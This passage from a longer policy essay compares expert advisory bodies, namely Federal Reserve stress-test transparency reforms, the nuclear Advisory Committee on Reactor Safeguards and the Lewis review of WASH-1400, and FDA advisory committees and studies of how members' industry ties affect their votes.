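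A clear example of advice on the office's measures concerns repos, which are short-term loans secured with assets such as government bonds. Regulators knew little about repos agreed directly between two firms without a clearing house. In April 2022 the office presented a plan to collect data on them, and committee members made several suggestions. Martin (2022) thanked them for these in *Remarks by James Martin to the Financial Research Advisory Committee*. The office adopted a rule to collect the data in 2024. Because it had drawn up the plan before consulting the committee at that meeting, the suggestions more likely affected how the office collected the data than whether it did.

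The committee probably no longer exists. Its charter was due to expire in January 2026 unless the Treasury renewed it, and in July 2026 the office's page still listed no meeting after October 2024. The office shrank from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 by the end of that September, and further cuts would leave 72, according to *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026). Congressional Republicans tried to close the office through a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate's parliamentarian disallowed the provision. The industry members' ties probably had little to do with the committee's decline, because the office it advised was losing staff and political support.

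### Publishing the models for everyone

Banks had long complained that the Fed's models were secret and their results hard to predict. Bank trade groups sued in 2024, arguing that opaque models had led to volatile results, according to Hintze (2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed opening its analysis to outsiders on a far larger scale than the council allowed. It invited comment on the models in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) and on the 2026 scenarios in a separate notice. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, cited the lack of a meaningful appeals process and the growing threat of litigation, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

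The Fed first reviewed comments on the scenarios. It received only five, but its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* runs to more than fifty pages, so outsiders can read what commenters objected to and how the Fed replied. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios substantially similar to its proposal. The 2026 test did not change banks' capital buffers, because the Fed froze them until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments.

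The Fed's board adopted the permanent changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to a Brazilian news report, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Each year the Fed will invite comments on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's projected capital drop rises from three points to five, the average is four, so the bank must cover only half the increase in the first year.

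The Fed expects its changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of requirements by about 50% without materially changing their total. Averaging alone would cut volatility by that much if each year's result were independent of the last. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the Fed relying on one that lacked credibility. Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* that the trade groups dropped their lawsuit in December.

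### Six professors or an open comment period

Open comment can catch errors that six part-time advisers would miss. A bank knows its own loans and can show that a model's estimates for them are wrong, and independent researchers can examine methods that previously only the Fed's staff and perhaps a few outsiders could see. The Fed also replies publicly. These are large advantages over the council, since there is almost no public record of its advice.

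The tested banks, however, have the most money and the strongest reasons to comment. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, joined other business groups in a letter on the models, after a separate letter on the scenarios. According to the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, the associations also wanted the Fed to propose all model changes for comment, which would give them more to respond to. Academics and public interest groups can also comment, but a professor gains little from spending weeks on someone else's loss model. Some did comment when the Fed consulted on its stress-testing policy before 2019, but that consultation drew only twelve comments in all.

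Comments can distort a model even if every one is correct. Suppose a model contains ten errors, five that overstate losses and five that understate them, and each shifts a bank's projected capital drop by 0.1 percentage points, so they cancel out. Banks will report the overstatements because correcting them lowers their requirements, but they have no reason to report the understatements unless these mainly favour a competitor. If the Fed corrects every error it hears about, the projected drop will be half a percentage point too low. For the bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that makes required capital $5 billion too low.

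Banks that know exactly how the published models treat each type of asset can also move into assets on which the models project small losses. If many banks do so, they end up with similar holdings, and one mistake in the Fed's model could hurt them all at once. Both concerns remain despite the Fed's estimate that total requirements will barely change, because both effects would build up gradually as banks comment and adjust their portfolios.

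A panel could correct some of this bias. The Fed could give the council the full list of accepted and rejected comments, ask it to search for errors that banks would not report, and publish its findings with a reply. Members would have to declare any banking clients, because Keller could hardly be trusted to check comments from a bank that pays her. The council's current page describes no such role. The page was still online in January 2026 and listed the same members as in October 2024, so the council apparently still exists. But this is weak evidence, because the page gives no meeting dates and the Treasury committee's page also stayed online long after its last listed meeting.

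## Nuclear power: the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the review of the Reactor Safety Study

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of nuclear reactors and, unlike the Federal Reserve's council, must publish its conclusions. Congress imposed that duty in 1957, after a dispute about a reactor near Detroit. The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. But the best evidence of what outside reviewers can change comes from the Lewis group, a temporary panel that the NRC set up in 1977 to examine its own study of accident risks.

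### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 miles from central Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Mazuzan and Walker's history *Controlling the Atom* describes it as the most technically demanding design in the first round of a government programme to demonstrate nuclear power. Its success depended largely on research that the government had yet to do. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both ran this programme and decided on permits, so it had to judge the safety of a project that it wanted to succeed.

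The committee already existed, but only as part of the AEC's own organisation. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), called the committee's report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety. The AEC did not publish the report. On 4 August 1956 it issued a provisional construction permit without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

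Three labour unions objected. The AEC held hearings in 1957, at which several committee members testified, and kept the permit in force. An appeals court overturned this decision in 1960, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling a year later. The Court held that the AEC could issue a construction permit if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. The AEC could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The Court's ruling concerned what the statute required at each stage, so it did not settle whether the committee's doubts were justified.

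In the summer of 1956, Congress was considering a bill to cover damage from nuclear accidents beyond what private insurers would pay for. The bill stalled. When Congress passed it in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act, it added provisions that gave the committee a basis in statute, required it to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, and made its reports public.

The new committee also wrote to a more senior official. In March 1956 the old committee sent its report on a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the AEC's general manager. The new committee addressed its letter on the same reactor, *The MIT Reactor* (1958), to the AEC's chairman.

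The Fermi reactor went ahead. The committee reviewed the company's application to run it at low power in October 1962, and four years later some of the reactor's fuel melted. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) examined the preparations for a restart. In 1956 the committee had declined to vouch for the reactor but had not predicted this accident, though the melting made its doubts look prescient. The reactor received its operating licence after the committee had gained its new legal status, so that status did not prevent the accident.

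### From staff evaluation to published letter

In a review, the regulator's staff first examine the company's application and write a safety evaluation. A subcommittee of members who know the subject then questions the staff and the company. The full committee hears from both, agrees on a letter and sends it to the head of the agency.

The review of a second reactor at the Fermi site took about three and a half months from the first subcommittee meeting to the committee's letter, *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant Unit No. 2* (1971). The subcommittee met at the site on 23 November 1970 and in Washington on 8 December and 24 February 1971. The company met the full committee on 11 December. The committee completed its review at a meeting that ended on 6 March and sent its letter three days later.

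The Federal Advisory Committee Act has since opened most of the committee's meetings to the public. A member who disagrees with a letter can attach comments to it. The NRC's executive director for operations normally replies in writing and explains what the staff will do about each recommendation. The Atomic Energy Act does not require this reply, and the NRC can license a reactor against the committee's advice.

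The Act lets the NRC's commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms. Members choose their own chair. They can also question applicants directly, so they depend less on the NRC's account of a reactor than the ESRB's scientists depend on the data the ESRB gives them.

Until 2025 the committee could also take up safety problems on its own initiative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1979 Letter Reports*, an index of the committee's letters, includes letters on pipe cracking and on how safety systems at the Indian Point plant could interfere with one another. The committee also wrote at least three times that year to Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw the NRC. Letters to Congress don't bind the NRC, but they make advice harder to ignore.

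### Members who have worked for the industry

Committee members serve part-time and count as special government employees, so they are subject to section 208, the criminal ban on taking part in matters that affect one's own finances, unless the NRC grants a waiver. When the NRC advertises for candidates, it warns that it will weigh any active involvement in the industry it regulates. A successful candidate may have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants. Past work for a utility or reactor manufacturer does not rule anyone out, and such a rule would be hard to apply because so much of the field's practical experience comes from industry.

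Recusal suits most of the committee's work, because each application concerns one plant or design. But if only three manufacturers compete for the same customers, a member who consults for one of them may also have to stay out of discussions of the rivals' designs, since a delay for a rival may help her client. And as with the bank loss model, recusal fails when the subject is a method for estimating accident risk at every plant, like the one the Lewis group had to review.

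### A study that made reactors look very safe

In 1972 the AEC began the study that the Lewis group later reviewed, an assessment of accident risks meant to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. Some officials had doubts. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC safety official, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the study that October. It became known as WASH-1400, its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after the professor who led it.

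The study used two kinds of diagram to calculate the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and shows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces it back to its possible causes. Analysts assign a probability to each step and combine the probabilities.

Like the two banks that hold the same mortgages, two pumps that share a cable can fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, and so can give far too low a figure for the chance of losing both. The problem was real, since the NRC had found that the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had a serious fire in 1975, broke its rules on keeping backup systems apart.

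The NRC presented the results confidently. Its press release put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

The AEC's own regulatory staff had commented on a draft in November 1974. Their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) has separate sections on reservations about the method and on the treatment of uncertainties. The Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, also commented. In March 1977 Udall asked the NRC to convene a review group that included critics from outside the agency, and the NRC created one that July under the physicist Harold Lewis.

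### What the Lewis group found

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the possible error in them. The study had too little data, could not properly quantify failures with a common cause, and used some questionable statistics. It probably underestimated some risks, such as those from fires and earthquakes. But it also gave too little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made its estimates too pessimistic.

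On television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but said nobody could measure whether they were. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record would be likely whether the true chance of a melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year or ten times higher, so nobody knew enough to justify a narrow error band.

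One of the worst statistical mistakes concerned reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency. The study had two estimates of the chance of a common cause failure, the higher a million times the lower, and took their geometric mean, which was a thousand times smaller than the higher estimate. If the two were one in 1,000 and one in a billion, for example, the result would be one in a million. Lewis and colleagues found that the lower estimate had no relevance to the problem and called the practice "most deplorable".

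The Lewis group also checked the study's replies to its critics. To defend its method, the study team had shown 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of four. The successful predictions were for simple equipment such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate determines the result, so they were poor evidence that the method worked for a whole reactor. In another reply, the team said radioactive strontium leaking into a small river would stay well below the permitted limit. The group repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the limit.

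The group was especially critical of the executive summary, which was by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policymakers. The summary compared reactor accidents with car crashes and hurricanes. Its charts counted only early deaths and left out people who would die of cancer years later, but labelled the deaths simply as "fatalities". Reviewers had often asked for the word "early" to be added.

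But the group called the study's method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare types of accident. WASH-1400 had shown that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed substantially to the overall risk, but the NRC's research and rules still didn't reflect this. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, was less optimistic than the others, and in a footnote he doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

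### A panel full of interested experts

Six of the panel's seven members had a stake in the subject. One of the panel's tasks was to assess comments from outside organisations. Lewis, von Hippel and Robert Budnitz had served on the American Physical Society's reactor safety group, which had submitted comments. William Rowe was a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency and Walter Loewenstein was a director at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and both employers had also commented. Herbert Kouts had run the NRC's research office when the agency published WASH-1400. The panel's report lists no comparable tie for the seventh member, Fredrik Zachariasen.

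A strict recusal rule would have left almost no qualified reviewers. The group noted that a large share of the people competent to review the study worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". The NRC instead balanced the group by choosing past critics and defenders of the study, along with people who had taken no position. The critics had an incentive to find mistakes, and the defenders' signatures made it hard to dismiss the result as an attack on nuclear power. Von Hippel could also record his disagreements, and he dissociated himself from a section that rejected the Union of Concerned Scientists' accusation that the study team had been dishonest.

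The ties to the regulator look more troubling. Saul Levine, the NRC's research director, had helped decide what went into WASH-1400. He then contacted Lewis about chairing the review, and the two drafted its charter and a list of proposed members, which the commissioners approved. In August 1978, a month before the group reported, Budnitz became deputy director of the NRC's research office. Lewis recommended that Budnitz finish his work on the panel anyway. In his covering letter, Lewis said the commissioners had never tried to influence the group. The group's findings make this believable, but the NRC could easily have avoided the doubt by keeping Levine out of the selection.

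### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979, a little over four months after it received the report. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary of WASH-1400. It agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. It continued to support wider use of the study's method.

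The commissioners also gave their staff detailed orders, which Hendrie enclosed with the statement:

- Staff had to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of WASH-1400, and could distribute further copies of the study only together with the Lewis report.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study. This search included statements by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, so the standing committee's own advice may have rested on the faulty numbers.

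The panel's influence is unusually easy to trace because the NRC quoted its findings in the policy statement, accepted them and said what it would change in response to each. Many of the criticisms were several years old, so the panel's main contribution was probably to make them impossible to ignore. Udall's pressure also mattered, because without it the NRC might never have asked for the review.

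The advice had less effect on safety priorities, at least at first. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the resulting leak and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Lewis group had said the NRC was neglecting this combination of a small leak and human error. The NRC had received the report in September, but it could hardly have retrained operators across the country before the accident.

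The Electric Power Research Institute disputed one of the group's main findings, that there was no way to tell whether the risk figures in WASH-1400 were too high or too low. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed with the group on most issues but argued that the figures were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Loewenstein, the institute's safety director, had just signed the group's report. The institute may have had good technical reasons, but it was also funded by utilities that benefited from a lower estimate.

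The NRC changed how it reviewed such studies. According to the NRC, its research office asked for comments on the draft of a successor to WASH-1400 and in June 1989 formed an outside committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Kouts chaired the committee, which praised the new study for consulting experts beyond those who had done the work. The NRC revised the text in response to comments before issuing the final version.

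### Delay, cost and duplication

Critics of the standing committee complain that it goes over work the staff have already done. Staff must prepare presentations on an evaluation they have finished, while the applicant pays its engineers to attend and waits for the committee's letter. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for much of its staff's time. If the committee agrees with the staff, as it often does, the applicant has paid for a second review that did not change the result.

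The delay from the committee's review can be modest. Its review of the second Fermi reactor took three and a half months in 1970 and 1971, a very small part of the time before the reactor entered commercial operation in 1988. The delay would matter more for a company that wants to build a standard design quickly.

The Lewis group's experience is good evidence against the charge of duplication. The group found that part of the NRC's staff had developed what it called, at worst, a "siege mentality" and had stubbornly defended an indefensible calculation about control rods. Another check by the same staff would probably not have helped. But the group was a temporary panel, so its experience supports outside review in general more than it supports a standing committee that examines every application.

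In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island proposed that the committee stop reviewing every application and choose the ones that needed its attention. In return, the committee would get more staff and the right to a formal response from the NRC. This compromise would have addressed much of the complaint about duplication while giving the committee more influence over the cases it took. Congress did not enact this compromise.

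### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 requires the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum (Federal Register, 2025). It also orders general staff cuts at the NRC but allows some functions to grow, including the licensing of new reactors. The NRC may therefore gain staff to process applications while losing people who question the results.

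The order also sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A committee review as long as the one for the second Fermi reactor would take almost a fifth of that time if no other work could proceed at the same time. This is the strongest argument for a shorter review, although the committee could also save time by starting before the staff have finished.

The order directs the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page about the committee paraphrases as "unique, novel and noteworthy". Applied literally, the paraphrase would exclude issues that are noteworthy but not novel, which the order's wording allows. Pipe cracking, for example, was already a familiar problem when the committee wrote about it in 1979. Familiar methods can also contain serious errors, as the Lewis group showed.

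An opinion article on Energy Central called the committee "traditionally important" and said the order predictably repeated long-standing industry criticisms of the NRC. Supporters of the order can reply that experts have little time and should not spend it reviewing another copy of an approved design. That is reasonable as long as the committee itself decides what deserves attention. But according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews*, an automated summary of a meeting notice from June 2025, the committee now does work beyond its statutory duties only when the NRC directs it to. It has thus lost most of its freedom to raise problems that the agency would rather leave alone.

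The committee was still meeting in June 2026, and the public could follow sessions online. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, which summarises that month's notice, describes the same limits. An executive order cannot repeal the duties that Congress created after the Fermi dispute, so the committee must still review applications for new power reactors and publish a report on each. The law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

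## Medicines: the FDA's advisory committees and the measured effect of industry ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its advisory committees are the best place to measure whether industry ties change advice. Members vote in public, often on a yes-or-no question about a single drug, and the FDA discloses some of their ties. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting. They can't do this for the ESRB's scientists, whose individual opinions mostly stay private, or for the Fed's council, which has almost no public record.

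The FDA's advisory committees rarely deal with systemic risk, because a bad drug doesn't make other drugs fail. But like the panels on bank models and reactors, they depend on experts who often have industry ties.

### From application to vote

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results. The agency's reviewers analyse the data themselves and may disagree with the company about what the trials show. For some applications, the FDA also convenes an advisory committee. The agency chooses the topic, the expertise and the questions, so the committee can't start work on its own.

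At the meeting, the company's employees and consultants usually present its case, FDA staff present theirs, and members of the public may speak. The committee then discusses the evidence and votes, for example on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA considers the discussion and the vote but makes the decision itself. It has no general duty to reply to the committee, but in practice its decision on the drug serves as a reply, which anyone can compare with the vote.

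Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the public meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise remain confidential. Transcripts become available within 90 days of a meeting.

Standing members serve for up to four years, and the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove them. The FDA also adds temporary members for single meetings. They made up half of the participants at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. This gives the FDA a good deal of influence over who votes on a particular drug. Temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's later action slightly more often than standing members' did (87.5% against 80.7%), but the difference could easily be due to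 chance.

### Screening and waivers

Voting members usually count as special government employees, so section 208 applies to them. Before each meeting they report their financial interests and those of their spouse and dependent children, along with any relationship that might make them look partial. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), FDA staff who find a financial conflict either recuse the member or seek a waiver, on the ground that the committee needs the member's expertise or that the interest is too small to matter. If a member only appears partial, the FDA can grant a similar permission called an appearance authorisation. The European Medicines Agency relies more on excluding people with ties.

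The two committees that review opioid painkillers met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals, seven appearance authorisations and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two firms that competed with the maker of an injection for leg pain. The FDA said it needed the member's expertise and that the shares were less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The cancer drug committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, more than any other drug committee.

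Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. Waivers remained rare, covering at most about 4% of meeting participants in any year from 2015 to 2024. The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons for granting it and the type and size of the interest, which is far more detail than the ESRB's forms provide.

The appearance authorisations are less visible than the waivers. FDA officials told the GAO that federal ethics rules generally prohibit the agency from disclosing them. They often concern past ties. *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Hayes and Prasad, 2018) cites an analysis that found at least one voting member with a past financial tie at 27% of 385 meetings. In 2019 the FDA also withdrew its ten-step guide to judging financial conflicts. It had not published a replacement by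 March 2026, although a 2012 law requires one. Outsiders can see which waivers the FDA grants but can't easily tell whether it treats similar members alike.

### The 2006 study

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked at the time for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Recusals were rare, at about 1% of members' attendances.

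At the 76 meetings where the researchers could compare industry ties with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, the share of voters with ties did not predict the result. But at the 23 meetings where the vote was split and at least one voter had a tie, individual voters with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one. For example, if half of those without ties voted yes, about 55% of those with ties would.

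The link was strongest for people with ties to a competitor, who were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug. Simple self-interest would predict the opposite, since approval creates a rival for the firm that pays them. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie might indicate a friendlier attitude to industry. For ties to the drug's own maker, the estimate was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.39. That estimate was based on only 11 meetings, so the study provides very little evidence about the most worrying kind of tie.

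The researchers also recounted the votes without anyone who had a tie. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. Some of this shift is arithmetic and would occur even if ties did not bias votes. If a committee votes 10–3 for a drug and loses two members who voted yes like most of their colleagues, the margin falls from seven to five. Up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin. The recount never reversed a recommendation, which is the more useful finding.

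Such reversals are possible, though. In 2005 a committee considered safety concerns about three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. People who had received consulting fees from any of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for those without conflicts. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the study's period.

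### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. This let her separate members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

She reports her results as odds ratios, where the odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting yes that members without ties had. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the ratio was 4.97, which would raise the same 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and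 its competitors had a ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically significant.

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor and that multiple ties are not. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from her p-values, are 1.0 to 2.1 for exclusive ties and 0.8 to 1.8 for multiple ties. These overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. The interval for advisory boards is about 1.6 to 15, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

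In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter mentioned two possible explanations for the pattern. A member with several clients depends less on any one of them. Companies may also compete to hire the best specialists, who might be harder to impress with a weak trial. Pham-Kanter warned that a rule favouring multiple ties could encourage doctors to collect clients to look unbiased.

The distinction may not carry over to systemic risk. Drug companies often want opposite results from a vote on one drug, while banks mostly share an interest in stress-test models that lower their capital requirements. If Dr Keller advised five banks instead of one, she would depend less on each, but all five would still prefer lower loss estimates.

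### What this means for a panel of 13

A bias in individual votes matters only if it can change the committee's advice. Suppose the members of a 13-member panel vote independently on a drug, and each member without ties has an even chance of voting yes. The table applies Pham-Kanter's ratios to two or three of the members.

| Members with ties | Expected yes votes | Chance of a yes majority |
|---|---|---|
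| None | 6.5 | 50% |
| Two with ties only to the sponsor | 6.7 | 54% |
| Three with ties only to the sponsor | 6.8 | 57% |
| Two on the sponsor's advisory board | 7.2 | 65% |
| Three on the sponsor's advisory board | 7.5 | 72% |

Ordinary ties to the sponsor move the expected result by less than a third of a vote. Three committee members who sit on the sponsor's advisory board move it by a full vote, which is enough to change many close decisions. The effect is smaller for a drug with clear benefits. If members without ties have a 90% chance of voting yes, a member with a tie only to the sponsor has a 93% chance.

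The table also describes panels with unusually strong ties. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, gives the median share of people with a reported conflict as about 13% per meeting. That would be one or two people on a panel of 13, some with ties only to competitors. The FDA would do better to screen strictly for advisory-board seats and shareholdings in the sponsor than to treat all consulting fees alike. At a conference reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, Pham-Kanter (who now publishes as Kanter) likewise said that the nature of a tie matters more than its existence.

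### Mixed results, and money that comes later

Other researchers have found weaker or opposite effects. ERG, a contractor that studied the question for the FDA in 2009 and had access to Lurie's data, found no statistically significant relationship between members' conflicts and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, an analysis in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found that the result depended on how a conflict was defined. Members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those with conflicts under a broader measure were significantly less likely to do so. Members' expertise was more strongly associated with their votes than either measure of conflict was. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, called the evidence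 on members' votes mixed.

The same review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Companies sometimes pay for patients' travel, and the FDA encourages speakers to disclose such support but does not require it. The speakers don't vote, but a committee that hears from many grateful patients may give less weight to data on side effects.

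Disclosure before a meeting also can't include money that arrives afterwards. Science (2018) investigated payments to advisers after their votes, some from the makers of the drugs they had reviewed and some from competing firms. A later payment doesn't prove that anyone promised it. Companies and the FDA both choose prominent specialists, so many advisers would have received industry money anyway. It would be fairer to compare later payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to equally prominent members who voted against it. But a member can hope for future work without any promise, and disclosure forms don't cover such hopes. A ban on accepting the sponsor's money for a few years after the vote would deal with this better than more disclosure, although some experts would then refuse to serve.

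### What the votes cannot show

None of these studies assigned ties at random. A cardiologist may support a drug because its maker pays her, or the maker may have hired her because she already believed in the drug, and her voting record would look the same in either case. The FDA's screening also complicates the comparison because it removes some members with strong ties before they can vote. If the screening works, the remaining ties will look fairly harmless, but that would not show that the screening is unnecessary.

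It is also hard to measure whether ties make advice worse, because researchers would need to know which drugs deserved approval, and even years of later safety data often don't settle that. A member who votes for the sponsor may be right, and members without ties may be too cautious.

A vote is also a crude summary of an opinion. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined how often cancer experts reported struggling to choose between yes and no. A member's vote doesn't reflect their influence on colleagues during the discussion. Some participants in the reform debate want to abolish voting for reasons like these. Lurie, who worked at the FDA after his 2006 study, argued for keeping votes when he testified for CSPI (2024). He described the relationship he had found in that study as "small". Without votes, nobody could repeat his study or Pham-Kanter's.

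### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure gives the audience more information, but an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 gives a reason to doubt that it is harmless. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, others when it was high. In one version, participants learned that their adviser profited from a high estimate.

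Advisers whose incentive was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose incentive stayed secret. Participants discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. For example, if a jar holds $20 and an adviser with a secret incentive suggests $23, a participant who accepts the advice guesses $3 too high. If the adviser suggests $28 after disclosure and the participant takes off $3, the guess is $5 too high. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a discount, or because they feel entitled to once participants have been warned.

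The same researchers found similar effects in later experiments. But Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure improved advice when advisers could avoid the conflict, because many preferred to have nothing to declare. There is little sign of this at the FDA. Lurie and colleagues found hardly any change in how often people at meetings on specific drugs declared ties after the agency introduced more detailed disclosure in January 2002.

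The coin experiment is also an imperfect model of a drug committee, because FDA advisers have reputations to protect and speak in front of other specialists, and the agency has its own analysis of the data. A reader of an ESRB declaration is in a weaker position than the agency, closer to that of someone guessing the value of the coins in the jar. Relying on disclosure alone would be unwise in either setting.

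### How often the FDA follows its committees

Daval and colleagues examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with the FDA's actions up to November 2022. The two matched in 88% of cases. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that received a positive vote and eventually approved a third (20 of 60) of those that received a negative vote.

The last figure makes the FDA look more dismissive than it was. Within a year of a negative vote, it had approved only 12% of the drugs. The drugs it later approved had a median delay of almost two years after the vote, and by then the company may have produced better evidence. A fairer criticism is that the FDA seldom asked the committee to reconsider a drug, holding a second vote on only eight. Six of these had received a negative first vote, and all six then received a positive vote and were approved.

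Agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Most drugs that reach a committee receive a positive vote and approval. If votes and decisions on new drugs had been unrelated, but each favourable as often as they were in practice, they would still have matched about 62% of the time. The actual rate is well above that, but Daval and colleagues note that advisers may simply predict what the FDA would do anyway, or that the agency may set up a meeting to get the answer it wants.

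Disagreements between the FDA and its advisers are better evidence of what advice without power can do. The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Their public objection made the decision much harder to defend. Congress investigated, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Its maker later withdrew it. The vote was only one cause of these outcomes, since Medicare applies its own standard and the evidence for the drug was weak regardless of the vote.

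### Fewer meetings and a different kind of panel

The FDA can avoid such embarrassment by not consulting a committee. According to Daval and colleagues, the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the rate at which the FDA agreed with its committees stayed about the same. That rate is high, but it covers only the drugs that a committee reviewed.

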